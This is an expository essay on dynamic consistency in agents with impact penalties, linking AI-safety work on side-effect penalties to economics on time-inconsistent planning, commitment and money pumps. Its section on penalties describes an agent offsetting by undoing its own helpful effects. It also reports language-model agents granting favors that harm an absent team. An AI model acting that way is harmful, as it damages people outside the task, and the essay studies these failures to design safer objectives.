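# Dynamic consistency in agents whose penalties depend on past impacts

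## Plans, penalties and times of evaluation

Dynamic consistency, or time consistency, is the property that an agent's evaluation of plans does not change merely because the time of evaluation changes. Economists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in people's saving, spending and procrastination. Research on AI safety has since added the case of an agent that pursues a goal and subtracts from its score a penalty for its impact on the world, summed over the steps of its plan. Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) gives a short proof that one such agent is dynamically consistent. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that agents of this family can have reason to restrict their own later choices, which economists usually treat as a sign of inconsistency. Whether the two claims conflict depends on which property each man meant, because the term "dynamic consistency" covers several.

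### Agents, plans and expectations

At each step, the agent picks an action and then receives an observation, and the record of both is its history. A plan, in Turner's usage, is a fixed sequence of actions, such as opening a door, walking across the room and sitting down. A contingent policy assigns an action to every history the agent might end up with, so it also covers what to do if the door won't open. Turner's agent works with fixed sequences, but at every step it searches again for the best plan over the remaining time and takes only that plan's first action. The time of evaluation matters because of this replanning. An agent that settled on a policy at the outset and then just executed it would never evaluate anything twice, so its evaluations could hardly conflict.

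The agent compares plans under uncertainty by their expected utility. A utility function scores each possible history (from 0 to 1 in Turner's setup), and the agent weights each score by the probability of that history. For example, a robot has to fetch a parcel and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is in the left-hand room. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the plan of going left has an expected utility of 0.7.

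The robot revises its probabilities by conditioning on what it observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the rule: once an agent becomes certain of something to which it had assigned a positive probability, its new degrees of belief equal its old ones conditional on that thing. Suppose the robot will pass a window on the way and see whether the parcel is in the left-hand room. Its value for the plan will then change from 0.7 to either 1 or 0. The average of these two values, weighted by their present probabilities, is 0.7, so the robot knows that the value will change but expects no change on average.

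### Why designers subtract a penalty

A designer who rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room will probably end up with a broken vase, if the vase stands in the way. The designer can of course penalize breaking the vase. But as Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out, the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and it may not be feasible to list every disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major damage for a tiny gain on the task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a formal result in the same spirit: unless the designer's stand-in for the true goal carries an astronomical number of bits of information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will bring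 about catastrophe. (The remedy studied there is to limit what the agent can do, which is a different thing from a penalty.)

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward by an amount that grows with how much its actions change the world or its own abilities. It is meant to be used instead of a full specification of human values, and the common hope in the literature is that "don't change much" is easier to specify. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these proposals, lists what the idea needs: a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do.

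Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state with which we compare it, $d$ measures the deviation between them, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the deviation counts. In an invented example, the short route through the vase has a reward of 1, the detour has a reward of 0.9, and breaking the vase carries a penalty of 0.5 after scaling. The short route then totals 0.5, so the robot takes the detour. If the task is instead to make an omelette for a reward of 10, breaking the eggs is just as irreversible as breaking the vase, but the penalty does not outweigh the reward, so the robot makes the omelette. A flat ban on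 irreversible changes would forbid the omelette at any reward, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

Much then depends on the baseline. Most candidates rely on a null action, the action designated as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. Doing nothing can be harmful. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box, and Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car that is about to enter a curve. Inaction can still serve as a baseline, because *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging how well the agent performs.

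The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but it fails as soon as anything else in the world changes. In one of the small grid environments that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry human. An agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because the human eating it would be an irreversible departure from the starting state. Comparing the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted prevents this interference but leads to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions. For example, when the belt carries a vase toward its destruction and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent and an intact vase now counts as a deviation.

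Offsetting is bad behavior, but a dynamically consistent agent can still do it, because consistency does not guarantee that a plan is good. The agent may intend from the first step to put the vase back and never revise its opinion of that plan.

A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. Before each action, it compares what would follow from the current situation if the agent acted with what would follow if it took the null action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. Catching delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent sets it on the belt, requires running both branches forward with the agent idle. Turner's penalty also compares each action with inaction at that point in the plan, but it measures changes in attainable utility, the score the agent could reach for each of a range of goals if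 it pursued that goal from then on. Because the comparison restarts as the agent moves, it raises the question of whether the agent is consistent over time.

Penalties on side effects reduce harm somewhat in current systems. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a trial in which agents built on large language models could grant one another favors at the expense of an absent team. With a penalty on harmful favors, the rate of harm among the "trap" favors fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5, so some of the reduction in harm came from less cooperation. However, the designers had specified the harm in advance, and a general impact penalty has to work without that information.

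### Inconsistency and learning

Turner illustrates dynamic inconsistency with sleep. Someone wakes up tired and wishes that their later self would go to bed early, but by evening they want other things, as they could have predicted that morning. Saving for retirement often follows the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save but, as each opportunity approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence first.

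A change of mind is dynamically inconsistent only if the earlier self judges that in situation X it should do Y, and the later self reaches X and prefers something else. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* describes a smoker who thinks cigarettes are worth the money on Tuesday but changes their mind on Wednesday after learning that they cause lung cancer. This need not be inconsistent, because the two selves know different things, and Tuesday's smoker might well agree that they should quit if smoking turned out to cause cancer. The morning self, by contrast, has already taken account of what the evening will be like and still wants the early night.

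Economists also distinguish time consistency from stationarity, which holds when a person's ranking of two dated rewards stays the same if both are delayed equally. Suppose it will rain this Monday, and someone prefers one umbrella that day to two on Tuesday, but prefers two next Tuesday to one next Monday. These preferences violate stationarity, but they can still be time consistent, because the person's preferences about any of these days need not change as time passes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) gave subjects choices between sooner, smaller rewards and later, larger ones, and found that some people satisfy one condition without the other. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices, and about half of the subjects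 whose choices were time inconsistent had stationary preferences. Acting differently as a deadline approaches is therefore not enough to show that an agent is time inconsistent.

### One name, several properties

Plan-value consistency, to give it a label, means that the value an agent now gives a plan equals the value it expects to give that plan later. Writing $V_t(p)$ for the value of plan $p$ at time $t$, and $E_t$ for the agent's expectation at that time, the condition is

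$$V_t(p) = E_t[V_{t'}(p)]$$

for every later time $t'$. The parcel robot satisfies it.

Ranking consistency concerns only the order of the options. An agent has it if, on reaching a situation, it orders the remaining options as it had earlier ordered them for that same situation. "Same" has to mean the same history, including the agent's own past actions. Without some such rule the condition is empty, because one can excuse any reversal by describing the later situation as a new one. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about expected utility theory, which can accommodate almost any preference if one describes the outcomes finely enough.)

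A third property is that the agent does not want to restrict its later self. The usual commitment test asks whether the agent would give something up now to remove some of its later options. The tired sleeper might, for example by handing the television remote to a neighbor.

A two-step example shows how these differ. At step one, a robot enters a kitchen and values its options for step two: washing the cups at 0.6, doing nothing at 0.5 and sweeping the floor at 0.4. Suppose that when step two arrives, the robot subtracts 0.2 from all three, so washing is worth 0.4, doing nothing 0.3 and sweeping 0.2. Plan-value consistency fails, since the robot valued "enter, then wash" at 0.6 and could foresee valuing it at 0.4 later. But the ranking is unchanged, so the robot still washes the cups as planned, and at step one it had no incentive to lock away the broom.

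The ranking can change if the robot subtracts from only some of the plans. If it subtracts 0.2 from washing and sweeping but not from idling, idling beats washing by 0.5 to 0.4, and ranking consistency fails too. At step one the robot prefers washing to idling by 0.1, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.1 to make idling impossible.

Plan-value consistency can also hold for every fixed plan even though the ranking changes. Suppose a radio in the kitchen is equally likely to be on or off, and at step one the robot thinks the radio is irrelevant, so it values washing at 0.6 either way. At step two it values washing at 0.4 if the radio is on and 0.8 if it is off. The average is still 0.6, so the equation holds for "enter, then wash". It also holds for the other two fixed plans, whose values don't change. But if the radio is on, the robot idles, although at step one it preferred washing in that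 situation. The equation fails for the contingent policy "wash if the radio is off, idle if it is on", which the robot values at 0.55 at step one but expects to value at 0.65 at step two. If the equation holds for every contingent policy, the ranking stays the same in every situation to which the agent gives positive probability, because one can compare two policies that differ only in that situation.

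Even if its ranking of actions never changes, the agent may want fewer options. Suppose the robot loses 0.2 at step two if the broom is within reach, whatever it does, and knows this from the start. Washing is then worth 0.4 when evaluated at either step. Without the broom, washing would be worth 0.6, so the robot would accept a loss of up to 0.2 to have somebody take away a broom it never intended to use. It would do so because the broom's availability lowers its score, not because it disagrees with its later self. Impact penalties that depend on what the agent could have done may have this effect.

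Suppose each action in the earlier plan of opening a door, crossing the room and sitting down carries a penalty of 0.1. The plan's total penalty is 0.3 before the first step, and 0.2 remains once the door is open. When the agent evaluates its plans again at this point, it can ignore the 0.1 already incurred, count it against every remaining option, or count it against only some of them. How does a penalty summed over steps, some of them already past, affect plan-value consistency, ranking consistency and the agent's willingness to leave its later self free to choose?

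## 1955 to 1990: How economists learned to detect dynamic inconsistency

Economists worked out the usual tests for inconsistency by studying people who plan their spending and later reconsider. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years and picks the plan that looks best today. He concluded that, in general, this person would not stick to the plan if free to reconsider it later, even if their tastes and means turned out exactly as expected.

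### Discounting by delay

A person may care about a future pleasure because of the date on which it falls or because of how far off it is. Strotz's example is champagne on September 26. If he looks forward to it because that day is his birthday, its weight need not change as the day approaches. If he gives it little weight because it is months away, the weight will probably rise as the months pass. At time $\tau$, his value for a consumption plan $C$ that runs from date 0 to date $T$ is

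$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt.$$

Here $u$ is the utility of what he consumes on date $t$, which can vary with the date (on birthdays, for example), and $\lambda$ is the discount function, which sets a weight according to the delay $t-\tau$. As time passes, only the discount function shifts.

The sum starts at date 0 rather than at the present, so it includes past consumption. This allowed Strotz to account for a person who enjoys their memories, but past consumption adds the same amount to every plan that is still open, so it cannot affect the choice. In a more general version, he let $u$ depend on past and future consumption "in as complicated a way as we please", provided that it did not depend on the date of evaluation. By this reasoning, an agent that keeps counting its past penalties can be consistent, even if its past actions affect the penalty for the next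 one, as long as it keeps scoring each whole sequence of actions by the same formula.

Today's best plan spreads consumption so that a little more on any date would add the same discounted utility. If the relative weights of two future dates change, the person shifts consumption from one to the other. The relative weights stay the same only under exponential discounting, $\lambda(t) = k^t$, where each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor $k$. Under exponential discounting, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide their consumption between 1957 and 1958 will choose the same division in 1957. Strotz called this the harmony case.

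Harmony here means ranking consistency, not plan-value consistency. If the discount factor $k$ is 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 on day 10 is worth 3.49 on day 0, and a reward of 15 on day 11 is worth 4.71. On day 10 they are worth 10 and 13.5. The agent could foresee both increases, and because the larger reward is worth 35 percent more throughout, the agent never wants to switch.

Now let the value of an amount $A$ at a delay of $d$ days be $A/(1+d)$, and compare the same two rewards.

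| Day of evaluation | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 7.50 |

On day 0, waiting one more day for the larger reward raises the divisor from 11 to 12, which barely reduces that reward's value. On day 10, it raises the divisor from 1 to 2, which halves the value. The agent is indifferent on day 9 and then reverses its choice, although it has learned nothing and the rewards are the same. Strotz supposed that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future in roughly this way, and that upbringing teaches them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. His example was a person who resolves to start saving next month, after satisfying a few current desires.

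Exponential discounting is the only consistent kind if the weights depend on delay alone. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the wider condition. Write $\delta(s,t)$ for the weight that the agent at time $t$ gives to date $s$. Its plans stay the same if and only if

$$\delta(s,t) = \frac{\sigma(s)}{\sigma(t)}$$

for some function $\sigma$. In other words, each calendar date has a weight of its own, and the passage of time only rescales all the weights together. An agent that always counts its birthday double can satisfy this condition, though its preferences are not stationary.

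### Agents that foresee their own reversals

How well an agent with the values in the table predicts its own later choices affects what it does. A naive agent plans on day 0 to wait for the 15, then takes the 10, to its own surprise. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift. Tyson traces the terms "naive" and "sophisticated" to a 1968 paper by the economist Robert Pollak. If a naive agent reconsiders continuously, it follows each plan only for an instant, so the path it takes may match none of its plans.

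An agent that foresees the reversal may commit itself in advance, by removing the tempting option or arranging a punishment for choosing it. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his men tie him up before the ship reaches the Sirens. He also gave more ordinary examples, such as savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. On day 0 the agent in the table values the 15 at 1.25 and the 10 it would otherwise take at 0.91, so it would pay up to 0.34 for a contract that binds it to wait.

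If no such contract exists, a sophisticated agent can still choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Suppose somebody offers to buy the agent's whole claim to the later rewards for 1 on day 0. A naive agent refuses, because it expects to collect something worth 1.25. A sophisticated agent sells, because it knows it will collect something worth only 0.91. Pollak showed that Strotz's method for calculating such plans was flawed, and in the debate that followed, economists treated the agent's successive selves as players in a game.

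### A policy that is best only in advance

In Strotz's cases, the agent's weights shift as time passes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a conflict between early and late plans without any such shift. Their policymaker has a fixed objective, knows the effects of its actions and considers the entire future, but other people act on their expectations of what it will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising the result was, because the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no greedy despot or clash of interests can explain it.

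Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people expect it not to protect houses there, they won't build any. But once there are houses on the plain, the government's best option is to build dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government protects them. Patents pose a similar problem. A government wants to promise inventors a monopoly so that they will do the research, but once the invention exists, letting everyone use it would be more efficient.

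The two-period version shows what the later decision leaves out. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the public's decisions, and $S$ the social objective. The public's responses are $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$, so people take the second policy into account already in period one. By period two $x_1$ is fixed, and a government doing the best it can from there sets

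$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

For the policy that is best when viewed from the start, the left side must also contain the term

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The extra term measures how people's expectation of the second policy changed what they did in period one. In period two, the government no longer has a reason to consider this effect. The two conditions agree only if the term is zero, for example because the public doesn't look ahead.

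Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose, for illustration, that unemployment is 5 percent plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, and that the government's loss is unemployment plus a quarter of the square of inflation. If the government promises zero inflation and people believe it, keeping the promise gives a loss of 5, while inflating by 2 percent lowers unemployment to 3 percent and gives a loss of 4. But people foresee this and expect 2 percent inflation. The government then inflates by 2 percent, with a loss of 6, because zero inflation would now raise unemployment to 7 percent and give a loss of 7. Unemployment is still 5 percent, so the government's freedom to choose again has raised inflation without reducing unemployment.

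The early government and the late one agree about every particular situation. Even on the first day, the government would say that dams are the best response to houses that already stand, and that surprise inflation would be beneficial if people expected none. So ranking consistency holds in the sense defined earlier, where the same situation means the same history. The government wants to commit in advance because its predictable later choices affect which history comes about.

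Kydland and Prescott suggested, as one remedy, a rule that Congress could change only with a two-year delay. They also remarked that a majority might rationally adopt a constitution that stops it from expropriating the owners of capital, because people save more if they trust that their wealth is safe. Later economists have doubted whether the plan that is best on the first day should bind later decisions. *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies* (Brendon and Ellison, 2018) uses a simple inflation model as an illustration, in which this plan starts with positive inflation and then lets it fall toward zero. A government that plans afresh in any later year chooses the same path starting from that year, so the original starting date is special only because the planner happened to begin then.

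### Remaking the plan

These cases suggest a direct test, which compares the agent's plan at the start with the new plan it makes at each later decision point. For the rewards in the table, the day-0 plan is to wait and the day-10 plan is to take the 10. The test requires no trades or other people, and it detects inconsistency in naive agents as easily as in people who know their weaknesses but haven't yet allowed for them in their plans.

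A sophisticated agent may pass because it has already rejected the plans it would later abandon. The agent in the table, for example, may plan on day 0 to take the 10, and then do so. To find the conflict, one has to ask which plan the agent would have adopted if it could have been sure of following through. Comparing only the agent's top choices can also hide changes further down its ranking, and following it along one path gives no information about situations it never enters.

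Observing an agent's consumption isn't enough to detect dynamic inconsistency, either. If utility is the sum of the logarithms of each period's consumption, however discounted, naive and sophisticated agents consume the same amounts. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* reports that the naive agent keeps revising its plans, but that an agent with unchanging tastes could have chosen the same consumption from the beginning.

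New information is the most common reason that an agent is wrongly judged inconsistent, as with the smoker who learns on Wednesday about lung cancer. To avoid this error, an observer can ask the agent at the start for a contingent policy, then compare each later choice with what the policy prescribed for that situation. But this works only if the agent had considered the situation in advance. In Kydland and Prescott's simulations of a tax credit for investment, policymakers chose the best rule by assuming that firms would keep investing as before. The firms adapted to the new rule, the statisticians revised their estimates, and the policymakers chose again. In one case the economy did better for two rounds, then deteriorated, and the process settled on a rule that was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another case the process never settled. Each revision corrected a wrong model,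 so the policymakers' repeated changes of plan are no evidence that their goals had changed.

The test can also give a false positive when only the values change, as when every value rises under exponential discounting. The comparison should therefore cover the order of the options as well as their values. A switch between options that were tied, like the two rewards on day 9, should not count as a reversal.

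### Offering a commitment

The commitment test detects the sophisticated agent that passed the replanning test. The most this agent would pay to restrict its future choices measures how much it expects to lose without the restriction. The naive agent would pay nothing, because it sees no need for a restriction.

Strotz's explanation for why people don't commit themselves more often was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes them willing to pay for more options. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the payer of the 15 will go bankrupt, and that the agent will find out by day 10. A contract that binds the agent to wait either way is then worth 0.7 × 1.25, or 0.875, on day 0. The agent refuses it, because staying free and taking the 10 is worth 0.91. The old conflict remains, though, because the agent would pay up to about 0.24 for a contract that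 bound it to wait only if the payer turned out to be solvent.

Willingness to pay for a restriction is also weak evidence that an agent disagrees with its later self. The flood-plain government would pay for a law against dams because the law changes what builders do, and the kitchen robot would pay to get rid of a broom it never meant to use. Motives are even harder to separate in ordinary life. The economist David Laibson argued that people's large holdings of hard-to-sell assets, such as houses and pensions, show that they want to constrain their future choices. Tyson replies that there are other reasons to buy a house, and that tax-advantaged retirement plans may be incentives designed by paternalistic governments and employers.

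Offering the restriction in secret, so that nobody else could ever learn of it or predict its effects, can help to tell these motives apart. A secret law against dams would be worthless to the government, because builders would still expect dams. But for the agent that wants to wait for the 15, a secret contract is as good as a public one. If an agent still wants the secret restriction, one has to check whether its ranking would change later or whether the option does harm just by being available. In 2020, Armstrong applied the commitment test to agents with impact penalties, for which the second explanation is a serious possibility.

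### Draining the agent by trades

In a money pump, the agent accepts a series of trades and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a dean who offers a professor a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the professor is back at his first offer, $60 poorer, and willing to start trading again.

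The professor's preferences are cyclic but never change, so the original pump detects incoherence within a single set of preferences, not dynamic inconsistency. But one can also build a pump for the rewards in the table. The agent starts with a claim to the 10 and pays 0.2 on day 0 to exchange it for a claim to the 15. On day 10 it pays 2 to change back, because it now values 15 a day later at 7.5, less than the net 8 it can have at once. It has paid twice and ends with the reward it started with.

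The main objection is that an agent that looks ahead can refuse to trade. On day 0 it can see that it will change back on day 10, so the first exchange would cost it 0.2 and leave it with 8 instead of 10. It refuses that exchange and loses nothing. Gustafsson accepts that foresight also prevents the standard pump for cyclic preferences, although there the agent refuses one exchange later. When only the last exchange costs money, the professor knows that if he moves to the associate professorship, he will then pay to move to the full one. He prefers the assistant professorship to the full one minus $20, so he accepts the first exchange, refuses the second and keeps his money.

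One reply is to make the exploiter more persistent, as in Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, where foresight no longer protects the agent. In the version that Gustafsson presents, the dean makes three offers in all, repeating any that the professor refuses. The professor accepts the last offer, whatever it is, because he always prefers the next job. If he has accepted the first exchange, refusing the second only postpones it, and he ends up as an associate professor. He would rather pay to end up as a full professor. If he refuses the first exchange, he also ends up as an associate professor, so he accepts all three offers.

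This argument uses backward induction, in which the agent predicts its last choice, uses that prediction to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the present. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, discuss a standard objection to this method. The objection is that the method assumes the agent would still be rational, and would still trust its own rationality, at points it could reach only by acting irrationally, even though an agent that has just made a mistake may have good reason to expect another.

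Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump avoids the difficulty by taking the payment first. The dean asks for $20 to let the professor keep the full professorship and end the matter. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship, and if he refuses that too, he will have to choose between the assistant and the full one. At that last choice he would take the assistant professorship. Knowing this, he would accept the associate professorship one step earlier. So at the start he is effectively choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate one, and he pays. Since the rational choice ends the game at once, Gustafsson doesn't need to assume that the professor stays rational after an error. One may object that paying is sensible, because the professor can't make his later self keep the full professorship. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given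 the preferences, and criticizes the preferences instead.

An agent whose ranking reverses over time can be exploited in the same way. Suppose it has a claim to the 15 but may exchange it for the 10 on day 10. On day 0, a seller offers to cancel the right of exchange for 0.3. The foresighted agent accepts and receives the 15, which it could have had for free by not using that right. This offer is both the money pump and the commitment test. Foresight therefore protects the agent from a cycle of trades, but not from having to pay to constrain its own later choice.

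Losing money through trade does not prove that an agent is dynamically inconsistent. Someone who sells shares on Monday and buys them back at a higher price on Tuesday may have read good news in between. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole arrangement in advance, since losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. An agent may also lose money because it judges each offer as if it were the last. Failing to take money from an agent proves little, too, if the exploiter never found the right trades. This matters for an agent with an impact penalty, which may turn down a trade that looks profitable because trading itself has an impact.

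Trades also test an agent's consistency only if we can tell when two outcomes are the same. The professor might refuse to pay $20 for a full professorship, saying that having it at that price is worse when he could have kept it for nothing. An agent who excuses a reversal by calling the later situation a new one makes the same move. Gustafsson responds by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. His backward-induction arguments also assume that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on earlier choices. Peter Hammond and Mark Machina used decision trees to argue about this assumption, and an agent whose later choices depend on its past impacts may violate it.

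## 1976 to the present: Whether the past should count in later choices

An agent that has already affected the world can either count or ignore that impact when it chooses its next action. Economists have long debated the same choice for decisions under risk. Peter Hammond wrote about naive and sophisticated planners in 1976, and by 1988 he had developed a theory of rational choice in which an agent considers only the consequences still open to it. Mark Machina replied in 1989 that some agents can stay consistent if they also consider the past. Whether an impact penalty should count past impacts depends on how the designer adds up the impacts.

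### Looking only ahead

A decision tree is a branching diagram. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance does, and each path ends in a consequence. Hammond required that the agent treat the part of the tree still ahead of it as a problem in its own right, and choose as it would if the tree had started there. Its evaluation is then separable, which means that what has already happened does not affect its ranking of what can still happen. (Hammond's 1988 paper presents this as a consistency condition. Machina and most later writers call it consequentialism, and use "dynamic consistency" for following through on a plan.)

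This requirement excludes some common attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The economist Maurice Allais made preferences of this kind famous in the 1950s. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have them, because dividing both chances of winning by four doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility.

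Now suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the agent gets nothing, and a 25 percent chance that it gets to choose between the $3,000 and the gamble. At the start it plans to gamble, because it prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 overall to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. But if it gets to choose and looks only ahead, it takes the certain $3,000, abandoning its plan even though it foresaw this exact situation.

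Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, state the general result, crediting Hammond. Under mild technical conditions, an agent that carries out the plans it ranks highest and considers only what can still happen must maximize expected utility. The agent with Allais's preferences therefore has to give up one of these two habits or change its preferences.

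Hammond (2022) thinks the agent should change its preferences. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. He then realizes that this is an error, because he would never spend that much on a radio if he already had the car. Hammond shows that an agent can avoid foreseeable mistakes in every finite decision tree only if its preferences satisfy the main conditions of expected utility theory. He concludes that the preferences Machina defends are irrational.

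### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, kept the preferences and rejected the requirement to look only ahead. People who violate expected utility theory don't evaluate the branches of a decision tree separately at the outset, so he saw no reason why they should start doing so halfway through. On his view, as Gul and Lantto report it, an agent that has run a risk without harm has consumed that risk, but the risk is still relevant. The agent in the example should therefore still count the 75 percent chance of getting nothing when it reaches the choice. It then compares a 20 percent chance of $4,000 with a 25 percent chance of $3,000, as it did at the start, and gambles as planned. It would not pay for a contract that binds it to gamble, because it would gamble anyway.

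Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. The coin favors one child, and the other asks for a new toss. If the mother looks only ahead, she has to agree, because she still prefers tossing a coin. The same would happen after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. If she counts the toss that has already taken place, she can give the treat to the winner.

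Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that the old toss might still count because the chance of getting something has a value of its own, even for the person who loses. If the mother tosses again after one child has won, that child's overall chance falls to a quarter and the other's rises to three quarters, which destroys the fairness she wanted. This explanation works only if she would have let the first toss stand had the other child won, because a mother who always tosses twice gives each child an even chance. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention an explanation that covers this case, which is that the treat belongs to the winner once the coin has landed.

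Bradley and Stefánsson then consider a case in which following through on a plan involves a loss. A decision maker can give a good to one person for certain, or toss a coin between two others, in which case whoever receives the good bears a small loss. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. But once the coin has landed, it seems more efficient to give the good to the person who was not in the draw. A myopic decision maker tosses the coin and then gives the good to that person anyway. One who foresees the switch and treats it as unavoidable never tosses the coin. A resolute one tosses it and honors the result. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that she can do so without ignoring her present reasons, because abandoning the result would cancel the chances she gave to the two people in the draw.

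Bradley and Stefánsson defend looking back only in some cases. In a different problem, an agent bets on the color of a ball from an urn and prefers bets with known chances. Halfway through, it learns something that makes the chances uncertain for a bet it had preferred. Bradley and Stefánsson think that an agent that stuck to its plan here would be ignoring what it had learned, and that nothing of value would survive from the earlier stage to justify this. So their defense of looking back depends on whether the past has left something that the present choice can preserve or destroy.

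Gul and Lantto find the example of the mother less persuasive. They accept that a past risk may matter if it has changed what the agent can still get. For other cases, they propose a weaker rule. If an option was among the best at the start, it must still be among the best when the agent later faces a choice that includes it and no new options. The mother breaks even this rule, because she wanted a toss at the start and refuses one later. Gul and Lantto attribute this to the fairness problem that arises when two people want something indivisible, and they doubt that it is relevant to rational behavior under uncertainty in general.

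### Sunk costs

One objection to Machina's view is that his agent honors sunk costs. A cost is sunk if no remaining option can recover it. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive loses the evening as well as the money. The 75 percent risk of getting nothing seems just as sunk, since the agent has survived it and can't change it by gambling or by taking the $3,000.

An agent may, however, care about the past for its own sake. *The Present Value of the Past* (Wolf, 1969) included past events in the utility function, with weights that decay over time at some rate. The agent's present actions may affect this rate, and so can protect or reduce the value of past events. For example, finishing a half-built bridge may keep years of earlier work from having been pointless.

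Hammond's theory leaves room for such concerns. He argued in 1988 that the consequences should contain everything the decision maker might care about, as Perea (2025) notes in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*. An AI-written summary of the 1988 paper, which Grilo (2026) posted in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives regret and sunk costs as examples. Grilo reports that Hammond praised the summary. If "$3,000 that I could have had for certain" is a different consequence from plain "$3,000", Machina's agent no longer violates Hammond's condition. But then the condition excludes very little, which is a familiar problem with redescribing outcomes.

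This worry is much weaker for an impact penalty, because the designer specifies before the agent acts that its total impact matters, rather than adding the total afterward to excuse a reversal. If the agent maximizes the expected value of its utility minus some function of total impact, it is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that treats whole histories as consequences. Hammond's theorem is no objection to it, so long as the end of each branch records the total. The agent does have to remember its past impacts, but this takes less memory than remembering what might have happened and didn't, as Machina's agent must.

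Past actions can also change how bad the next one is. Another glass of wine is worse for a driver who has already drunk four than for one who has drunk none. The first driver can't undo the four glasses, but they affect what the fifth will do, so counting them is not honoring a sunk cost.

Harms that add up from tiny steps are a harder case. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) begins with a doughnut shop that White passes on his way to the train. One doughnut makes practically no difference to his health, however many he has eaten before, but having one every time would harm it. In the philosopher Warren Quinn's version, a man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always seems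 to have good reason to go up. Yet at 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to switch the device off.

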